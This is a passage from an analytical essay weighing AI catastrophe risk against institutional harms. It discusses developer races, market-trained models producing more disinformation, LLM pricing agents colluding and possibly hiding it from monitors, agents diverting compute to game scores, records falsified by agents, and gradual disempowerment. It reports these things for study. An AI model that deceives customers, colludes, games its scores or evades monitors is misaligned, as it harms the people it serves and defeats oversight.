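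Defenders of Lovely's view can reasonably reply that private owners can expect enormous returns from buying computers for AI, while an official who spent a fifth of national income on them would gain little personally. Governments also have to consider stability and public support, so they may be more willing to pay to reduce a risk that falls on everyone. These differences probably help explain why the leading developers are companies. On balance, capitalism seems to speed up the race, but rivalry between states could sustain one without it. A reform that removed the profit motive but left that rivalry in place might therefore slow the race without ending it.

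### Whether slower development would be safe

The race model assumes that a team can eliminate risk by choosing a safety level of 1, so it is not evidence that careful developers would build safe AI. Suppose instead that even complete precautions work only 70% of the time. The teams would make the same choices as before, because the value of every success falls in the same proportion, whichever team wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of capabilities, the risk would rise from 42% to 59%. Ending the race would lower it to 30%, and only better technical methods could remove the rest. If engineers perfected those methods but the race continued, the risk would still be 42%.

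Slowing down lets developers use the precautions they already have and gives them time to invent better ones. Amodei thinks the second benefit is new. He says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the systems of the time were too limited to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those systems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current systems deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can study, so he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says he would use the time to improve monitoring and containment, research alignment, and develop both methods for seeing what happens inside an AI system and tests that a system cannot easily evade.

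Others doubt that a modest slowdown is enough. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. Altman and Brockman say that a system far beyond human understanding might be uncontrollable even if perfectly aligned. If they are right, people would have to limit how capable AI becomes as well as give alignment research more time.

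Delay also carries a risk, because more competitors may catch up in the meantime. In the version of the model where hostile teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China during any slowdown. The restrictions might limit the number of competitors, but they could also increase the enmity that the talks between the two governments are meant to reduce.

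## What happens when AI works inside existing markets and governments

The race between developers affects how safe AI is when it goes on sale. The harm it does also depends on the companies, campaigns and governments that use it. They will mostly give it the goals they already have. If harmful results serve those goals, a capable and obedient AI could produce more of them. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

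### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, for three competitive tasks: selling electronics listed on Amazon, campaigning for real political candidates, and posting about news stories. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. The model in training wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story, the audience chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, and used a separate model to check the messages for harmful content.

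| Job | Model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7%, 7.2%; populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1%, 6.4%; populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
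| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7%, 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8%, 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0%, 1.4% |

The trained model won 55.9% of the time, a gain of 5.9 points over the 50% expected in an even match. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the number of deaths as 80 instead of 78.

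The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" means that the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first result came from Llama and the second from Qwen under a simpler training method.

The figures also give reason to doubt that the models had to deceive to win. After training, 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches had won, and honest ones in their place would have won half the time, the deception would explain only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as clearer writing or exaggeration too mild for the check to catch. A company could perhaps remove the deception and keep most of the extra sales, whereas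 the rats on Alexander's island that kept making art died out. But the company has little reason to look for a fault that harms its customers rather than itself.

The simulated audiences are a further limitation, because they cannot return a product or look up a fact. El and Zou also showed some of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This result was close to the simulation's, which shows that the persuasiveness carried over to real people, but not that real buyers reward deception. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with facts such as age, income and education, misrepresentation and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

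### Pricing agents that divide up a market

Competing companies can also harm customers by cooperating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models need no special training for each market and follow instructions in plain language, so businesses could adopt them much more easily.

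*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put large language models in charge of simulated firms that sell several products. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and the more of a product the firms make in total, the lower its price. The agents were not told to collude and could not communicate directly, yet they divided the products among themselves.

An example shows why splitting a market can be profitable. Suppose two firms sell the same two products, production costs nothing, and each product's price is $120 minus $1 for every unit of it on sale. If both firms compete in both products, each makes 40 units of each, the price is $40, and each firm earns $3,200. If they split the market, each makes 60 units of one product, the price is $60, and each earns $3,600. A firm that broke the arrangement by also making 30 units of its competitor's product would earn $4,500, but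 only until the competitor retaliated.

The firms are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the farmers on the polluted lake, who harm each other by failing to cooperate. But the firms do manage to cooperate, which harms their customers.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market to compare two ways of preventing collusion. They ran each of three conditions 90 times, with pairs of agents that used either the same model or different ones. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, written instructions forbade collusion. In the third, a public rulebook set out penalties and ways to regain good standing. One program checked the market's results for evidence of collusion, and another imposed the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed an agent's decisions directly.

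Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced rules. The written ban made no reliable difference. Similarly, the fish farmers' pact failed until someone could fine the people who broke it. Changing the incentives was enough to prevent most of the harm, although better training might have done so too.

Enforcement was unusually easy in this test because only two firms were competing and the enforcing program had access to the whole market's results. The rules punished signs of collusion in those results, and the researchers measured collusion from the same kind of evidence, so agents that learned to hide the signs would have appeared not to collude. The researchers warn that agents can coordinate through channels that simple monitoring misses. In a real market, a regulator would also have to run the program, and it would face lobbying from the companies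 it fined.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, propose this approach for AI safety in general. They argue that training cannot guarantee a model's goals, so people should design environments in which obeying the rules is the model's best choice. This is sensible for agents that value profit and cannot escape the penalties, but it protects much less against a system that can deceive the monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own records, though in small ways.

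### A market in which agents neglect their work

The colluding agents benefited their firms at customers' expense. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices would restrain agents that also cheat their owners. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

In his model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power, *A*. The agent uses an amount *a* for the firm's work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that raises a score the owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. It chooses the split that maximises

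*m*(*X*) × *Π*(*a*) + *f*(*b*),

where *Π*(*a*) is the firm's profit and *f*(*b*) is the agent's score. *X* is the total amount that all agents divert. The more they divert, the likelier a disaster that hits every firm at once, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit a firm can expect to keep once that risk is counted. The agent diverts computing power until the last unit would add as much to expected profit as to its score:

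*m*(*X*) × *Π*′(*a*) = *ψ* / (*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from one more unit of diversion. A larger *ψ* means the agent gives more weight to its score, and *b*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the gain from further diversion shrinks.

Wages are a price that partly limits how much the agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which raises the left side of the equation and draws agents back to work. Workers bear some of the cost of this limit through lower wages.

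The risk of a shared disaster weakens the discipline. Diversion makes a disaster more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profits, while the agents' scores are unaffected. This makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert even more. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different outcomes depending on what agents expect each other to do. In an example Pinter gives, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and the economy has three possible outcomes. The risk and output figures below follow from his formulas.

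| Computing power diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

The middle outcome is unstable. If agents keep adjusting their expectations to what they see, a small rise above 35% leads to the worst outcome and a small fall below it leads to the best.

The result depends on the assumption that a disaster would leave the agents' scores unchanged. If scores fell in the same proportion as profits, the feedback would disappear. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that gets credit for passing a test today, whatever happens to its owner later.

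Pinter also finds that private investors can install too much AI, because each ignores how its own investment adds to the shared risk. Taxing AI, the usual remedy for such an externality, does not always work. In an example with two industries, more AI in one makes the other's product scarcer and more valuable, so agents in the second industry do more useful work and total diversion falls. A small shift in all firms' spending from extra computing power to checking what their agents do is a more reliable improvement. Technology that let owners prevent diversion completely would eliminate the overinvestment, which prices can only reduce.

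No one has measured how much computing power agents divert across an economy. To get plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, about 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of computing power, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a shared loss of at least 5% of output. Each set of central answers led to a single outcome. But two of the models' 36 more detailed scenarios implied that the chance of such a loss was much higher, at about 68% and 83%.

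These values are very weak evidence. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an input to the exercise, not a finding. The models had even less relevant data to draw on here than when other researchers asked them about extinction. His theory is more useful for showing when markets would fail to restrain AI than for estimating how likely they are to fail.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control to AI that does exactly what its users ask. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these systems have always needed people to function.

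Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators depend on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse orders to fire on their neighbours.

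AI could break this connection by doing people's work. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A bad policy that makes people 10% less productive would cut its revenue by 8%. If AI companies supplied 90% of the revenue and people only 10%, the same policy would cut it by 1%. Automated police and weapons would also replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

AI could replace people in work and decision-making without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets faster software decide. Software can also be copied quickly, while a person takes years to train. Employers have to pay for pensions and safety rules that don't apply to machines. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them will spend years learning it, which makes the machines more necessary.

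At first, people might become richer while losing influence. The economy could grow quickly, and people could have a good income from shares or government payments, but AI systems would make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. In the worst case, people would later compete with AI for land and energy and be unable to afford necessities.

Culture has a similar safeguard. A belief needs people to spread it, so one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and shared most stories and arguments, and provided most companionship, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and researchers could then draw out similar behaviour from other companies'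 models.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one system, such as the economy, can increase the burden on another, such as the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stop depending on employers but become completely dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If the state instead regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what citizens read and believe. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did.

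The best historical evidence for this argument comes from *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Many are autocracies, and some use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of one source of accountability. But no state has yet stopped needing its people's labour and military service as well as their taxes, so we don't know whether institutions would survive that.

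Aligning individual AI systems better would not prevent this outcome, because it could happen even if every system followed its instructions perfectly. Different incentives might prevent it. Of the routes from AI to catastrophe, gradual disempowerment therefore best supports the claim that incentives are the real danger. But it also requires advanced AI, because companies and states have so far always needed people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's share of economic and political decisions, requiring human oversight, and taxing AI revenue. They admit that such measures would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and that countries that adopted them could fall behind others. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

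### Myerson on concentrated power

Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel Prize in economics for work on designing rules that give people good incentives, expects a similar but less complete change. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides jobs into two groups that became visible during the Covid pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send out more information. "Caretakers" had to be somewhere in person, for example to look after patients or repair machines.

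Electricity and motors replaced muscles and helped information travel, which increased the demand for networkers. The large, educated middle class that resulted may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this, because developers can in principle train it to do any job a person does over the internet. As administration becomes cheaper, Myerson expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them.

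He also thinks markets may underinvest in human skills, because a company that trains an employee may then have to pay them more, a cost it avoids by investing in machines. He therefore suggests taxing AI to subsidise education.

Myerson differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over who ends up with power. He worries about a small number of people, while they think even those people may hand over control to AI. If Myerson is right that caretakers will still have work, governments will still depend on nurses, builders and mechanics and cannot easily ignore them, unless robots become capable enough to do their jobs.

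Myerson argues that concentrated power could undermine national political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. His earlier research on federalism suggests that local government matters because a mayor or governor who does well becomes a credible candidate for national office, so national leaders face more competition. Local government would also give caretakers influence in the places where they work. But a mayor has little power over a global company, so strong local politics may protect democracy better than it protects people's share of the economy. Myerson describes all current predictions about AI's effects on society as informed speculation.

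### Whether people would keep control

A common response to the theory of gradual disempowerment is that AI aligned with its users would warn them in time. It might tell a company's owner that replacing every employee would eventually leave people powerless, or tell a voter which party would prevent this. But a warning does not change anyone's incentives. Each fish farmer could foresee the ruin of the lake and still gain by switching off his filter. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that each AI can serve its user while the system as a whole drifts away from what people want. Warnings would help much more if they led to an enforceable agreement, which AI might also help people negotiate.

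Others expect the owners of AI to stay in charge, since shareholders can replace managers and keep the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners had most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision might also lose to competitors who didn't. But the landowners declined slowly, and many of their descendants stayed rich. Even if owners did keep control, most people own few shares, so owner control would do more to prevent rule by machines than the rule by a few people that Myerson fears.

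Voting may be a better safeguard, because the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions, for example, even though retired people no longer work or serve in the army. But pensioners also have allies among working people, who have parents and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone's labour mattered, those allies would have no more economic power than the pensioners.

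Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue but lose much of their effect. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what the laws mean, and an automated security service could stop protests before they grew. But these changes would take time, and voters could act before governments stopped depending on them. They would be most likely to succeed early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

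The theory also assumes that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's. But mass unemployment could interrupt progress by reducing the sales that pay for new data centres, or by bringing to power a government that restricts AI. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that progress can be interrupted, though only for weeks so far. A longer interruption would give people time to change the rules, but it could do great harm if it came through an economic collapse or a revolt.

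## Calculating which risk is larger when the causes overlap

Gradual disempowerment would require both capable AI and institutions that reward people for handing it control, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. The race between developers also belongs on both sides. The simplest calculation is to ignore this overlap and work out how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be to outweigh the harm that institutions do every year.

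### The break-even probability

If institutional failure causes *D* avoidable deaths a year for *T* years, and an AI catastrophe would kill *N* people, the earlier formula for equal expected deaths becomes

*p* = *D* × *T* / *N*.

If 10 million people die each year for the roughly 75 years left in this century, and the world population is 8.2 billion, the threshold *p* is about 9%. The range of 3.1 to 9.1 million avoidable deaths a year from pollution, tobacco and resistant infection gives thresholds of 2.8% and 8.3%.

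Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, far below the low threshold. The tournament's AI specialists gave 3%, just above the low threshold. The median in the latest AI Impacts survey, 10%, exceeds both thresholds, but that survey's question had no end date and included outcomes other than death.

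AI could also kill many people without causing extinction. The specialists gave a 12% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If 3 of those 12 percentage points are for extinction and the other 9 are for disasters that kill exactly a tenth, the expected toll is about 320 million. The same method gives 45 million for the superforecasters. Institutions would cause between 233 and 683 million avoidable deaths over the period, a range that includes the specialists' figure but is well above the superforecasters'.

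Counting years of life instead of deaths strengthens the case that AI is the larger danger, because pollution and tobacco mostly kill older people. If an avoidable death takes 15 years from its victim, while the average living person would lose 45 to extinction, the thresholds fall by two-thirds, to 0.9% and 2.8%. Better institutions would also lower the thresholds, halving them if the annual death toll fell steadily to zero by 2100.

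### Adding people who are not yet born

If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those lives count as much as the lives of people now alive, *N* rises to 108.2 billion. The threshold for 10 million deaths a year then drops from 9% to 0.7%, and the range becomes 0.2% to 0.6%.

100 billion is a small number by the standards of philosophers who study the subject. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. It estimates 10<sup>14</sup> future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and up to 10<sup>45</sup> if conscious digital beings spread across the galaxy. Unlikely scenarios with huge populations account for most of the average. For example, a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years contributes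 a hundred times as many expected lives as the certainty of ten billion per century for a million years.

Some philosophers deny that preventing a life is comparable to ending one. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. On her view, the thresholds stay near 3% and 8%.

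Anyone who counts future people should also count future deaths from institutional failure. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 100 billion births would take some 770 years. If today's avoidable deaths continued throughout that time, the thresholds would rise back to 2.2% and 6.5%. These deaths are unlikely to continue for that long, since tobacco use is already falling, but the low thresholds depend on people fixing these problems by 2100.

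Institutions can cause existential catastrophes too. If *q* is the probability that they do, the threshold becomes

*p* = *D* × *T* / *N* + *q*.

The table counts the whole risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics as institutional risk and, for Ord, the risk from climate change too. It also includes 100 billion future people. Ord's estimates cover a longer period and use broader definitions than the tournament's, so each row is best read separately.

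| | Existential risk from AI | Existential risk from institutions (*q*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3.5% | 3.7–4.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.3–0.7% |

By Ord's estimates, AI is clearly the larger risk. The superforecasters' estimate for AI falls within the range of thresholds, so on their figures the answer depends on how many deaths better institutions could prevent. If there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the yearly deaths hardly affect the threshold, so only the two existential risks matter and AI is the larger risk in both rows.

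These figures overstate the institutional risk because no reform would remove all risk of nuclear war or pandemics. But they also understate it by attributing all the risk from AI to the technology, when competition between developers may cause much of that risk.

### Why the shares of blame exceed 100%

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on whether developers are racing and whether engineers have solved the alignment problem. The probabilities below are illustrative.

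| | Developers race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | 10% | 1% |
| Alignment solved | 2% | 0.5% |

If the initial risk is 10%, ending the race would remove 90% of that risk, and solving alignment would remove 80%. An advocate of institutional reform and an alignment researcher could each truthfully claim their share. The shares add up to 170% because most of the danger in this example requires both causes, so removing either one prevents it.

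Death tolls from smoking and air pollution overlap in the same way. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes such overlaps as an advantage because they offer a choice about where to intervene. In the AI example, people could likewise start with whichever repair was easier.

A fair division of the blame has to deal with the order of the repairs. Together they would lower the risk by 9.5 percentage points, but whichever comes first gets most of the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every possible order. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value of each player in a cooperative game is the amount that player adds, on average, when the players join in random order. Treating the two repairs as players gives this result, in percentage points:

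| Order | Ending the race | Solving alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ends first | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Alignment comes first | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Average | 5.25 | 4.25 | 9.5 |

The Shapley division is attractive because the shares add up to the total and causes with identical effects get equal shares. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, illustrates this with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither gets any credit if we count only what would have changed in his absence, whereas the Shapley division gives each man half.

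But the result also depends on how one lists the causes. Suppose the race consists of rivalry between companies and rivalry between states, and would end only if both did. There are now three repairs to put in order, so alignment's share rises from 4.25 to 5.5 points and each rivalry gets 2. Alignment is now the larger cause, although no probability in the example has changed.

This freedom can reverse the main comparison. Ord's estimates put AI at 10% and institutions at about 4%. If the illustrative table described the causes of his 10%, counting all the risk that ending the race would prevent as institutional would put institutions at about 13% and AI at 1%. The two-way Shapley division would put institutions at a little over 9% and AI at just under 5%. The total risk is the same in each case, so some disputes about which danger is larger are about how to divide the risk they share.

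The repairs may also affect each other. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) use the same kind of averaging to divide responsibility for stroke among its causes. They point out that a better diet lowers blood pressure, so an analysis that ignores this link misjudges how much changing the diet would help. Similarly, ending the race would give researchers more time to solve alignment.

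A Shapley share is also not a guide to what to do next. Alignment research could remove only half a percentage point of risk if a treaty were certain to end the race, but eight points if no treaty were possible. Its Shapley share is 4.25 points in both cases.

Sempere argues that donors would still do better to maximise their Shapley shares than the difference each makes alone. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each might join because they credit themselves with the full 100, although the separate projects would be worth 200 in total. The example shows the danger of counting the same credit more than once. But if the twenty can talk to each other, they can compare 100 with 200 without dividing the credit.

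### What more effort would achieve

A donor or government needs to know how much harm its next dollar would prevent, which may depend little on the size of the problem. Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets against malaria as a benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 250,000 lives. To save as many people now alive, on average, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Counting 100 billion future people as well would lower the required reduction to 0.0002 points.

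Those reductions look small, but nobody knows whether spending the next billion would achieve them. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the money would have to remove about 1/3,300 of that risk to match the nets, counting only people now alive. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the money would have to remove about 1/125 of it.

The cost of saving a life through institutional reform can be equally hard to estimate. According to estimates from nuclear experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues, spending $500 million would raise the chance of a secure network between leaders by ten percentage points. If the network provides a sixth of the benefit they expected from all six policies, that money lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. The cost per life saved would be $120,000 if the catastrophe killed 10 million people, the survey's minimum, and $1,200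 if it killed a billion.

The amount already spent matters because people usually fund the best opportunities first. Suppose one problem is expected to kill 600 million people and receives $20 billion, while another is expected to kill 200 million and receives $1 billion. If each doubling of spending prevents 5% of a problem's expected deaths, an extra $1 billion would prevent about 2 million deaths from the first problem and 10 million from the second. Neglect is therefore a reason to work on a problem, unless people neglect it because they have no idea how to make progress.

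The advantage of funding a neglected problem shrinks as the problem receives more money. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments show only that some ways of improving the far future are worth more than the alternatives now, and leave open whether this would remain true after substantial investment. A strong case for spending a first billion dollars on alignment research therefore does not by itself justify spending a hundredth billion.

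Timing can matter more than either size or neglect. Delaying control of pollution, tobacco and resistance by ten years would lead to 31 to 91 million deaths at the rates above, but people could still solve the problems afterwards. If alignment matters at all, engineers have to solve it before anyone builds a superintelligence they cannot correct. This is a reason to do alignment research early, and an equally good reason to reform the institutions that drive the race, since a treaty signed after a loss of control would be useless. The argument does not apply to reforms such as a tobacco tax, which saves lives whenever a government introduces it.

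### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think calculations like these are unsuitable for practical decisions about existential risk. Multiplying values by probabilities works well for insurers, who have long records of similar events. Existential risks have no such record, so Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord's one in six for the same reason Shendruk criticized Hubinger's 10%. The calculation also requires deciding what a good future contains, and so far a small, unrepresentative group of researchers has decided this for everyone else.

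They also object to *fanaticism*, the conclusion that a large enough benefit justifies great effort however unlikely it is. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the expected value of accepting is enormous. The same reasoning applies to the far future. If it might contain 10<sup>45</sup> lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>30</sup> would outweigh saving everyone now alive.

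According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own, and that the probabilities in their argument may be too large for the problem to arise. The second reply is convincing about the total risk from AI if that risk is between 0.38% and 10%, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters. It is less convincing about a single donation, which might change the risk by a billionth. Cremer and Kemp add that the second reply avoids the general question of which speculative dangers deserve attention, and they suggest ignoring any that fail a basic test of plausibility.

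*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a more principled limit on using expected value, based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The paper argues that we are already very uncertain about how well the world will go, and that given this uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value usually dominates its rivals. The argument fails when the higher value comes from a minute chance of an astronomical payoff. Under this approach, a government could use expected value to compare a treaty with a clean-air law and still reject the wizard's offer.

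Very low probabilities also deserve suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (*Probing the Improbable*, 2008) point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Halstead puts the direct existential risk from climate change at 1 in 100,000. If there were a 1% chance that his reasoning was flawed, and the risk in that case were 0.5%, the overall risk would be about six times his figure. This supports the critics who think researchers have dismissed extreme warming too readily.

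Cremer and Kemp also object to separating direct risks from risk factors. They say nobody understands society well enough to draw that line, and that a field searching for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would ask instead how much a given process raises the overall chance of extinction. That is a better question for overlapping causes, because answering it means considering the effect of a change, without having to divide the blame. It still requires estimates of probability, so it does not avoid the uncertainty they complain about.

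They also criticise Ord for recommending research on aligned AI over delaying or stopping AI development. In the illustrative table, alignment alone would leave a 2% risk, while ending the race alone would leave 1%. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that governments can restrain a technology. The treaty is encouraging but covers an easier case, since few governments or companies expected to profit from controlling the weather.

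### Whether concern about AI crowds out present harms

Fear of AI could draw effort away from present harms even if the fear is justified. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in Nature called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for discussion of actual risks instead.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed participants five news headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and showed a control group none. The existential-risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently distract them from its immediate harms.

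One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons and did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so it was probably due to chance. Each participant saw only five headlines, so the experiments are still weak evidence about the effects of years of alarming coverage.

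The experiments did not measure the effect on organisations, which remains unknown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

An organisational effect would be hard to prove. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the argument requires talk of extinction to increase hype and investment, and these to draw effort away from present harms. The paper doubts both steps. ChatGPT's success may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear. To settle the matter, researchers would have to track the budgets and staff of regulators and foundations, and estimate what those organisations would have done otherwise.

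Warnings about extinction may also have less influence than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, whereas concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed, but their finding is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's observation that people are more concerned about immediate harms.

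Some work helps with both kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing that damage helps prevent a catastrophe. Other work competes for resources. If an agency has twenty inspectors, those auditing hiring software are not available to audit a leading AI laboratory at the same time. The agency could hire more, and a public worried about both problems has reason to pay for them.

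## How AI could help repair failing institutions

AI could also reduce the harm that institutions do, which complicates the comparison between the two dangers. If it prevented a tenth of the 3 to 9 million avoidable deaths a year from pollution, tobacco and resistant infection, each year's delay in developing it would mean 300,000 to 900,000 more deaths. Much of that benefit might come from fairly limited systems, so it is not necessarily a reason to hurry towards superintelligence. The research organisation Forethought thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to coordinate, find deals that benefit everyone and hold each other to account.

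| Failure | Tool | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Externality, such as a factory's smoke | Software that bargains for each person affected | Makes small deals worth arranging |
| Broken agreement, such as a fishing quota that crews ignore | Automated monitoring | Makes cheating easier to detect |
| Political deadlock | Mediation | Finds wording or trades that both sides accept |
| Badly designed rule, such as a tax that people can dodge | Simulation | Exposes some faults before the rule takes effect |

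### Cheaper bargaining

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, polluters and their neighbours would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them together. The law would affect who paid whom, but it would not need to forbid the pollution. Coase knew that bargaining is never free, and his argument helps explain why such deals are rare.

Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 1,000 residents $0.10 a day, or $100 in all, and the factory could stop it for $60. The residents could pay the factory to stop, for a total gain of $40. But if finding everyone, negotiating and collecting the money costs $0.05 per resident, bargaining costs $50, which is more than the gain, so no deal is worth making. If AI agents could do the same work for $0.01 per resident, bargaining would cost $10 and the deal would leave a gain of $30.

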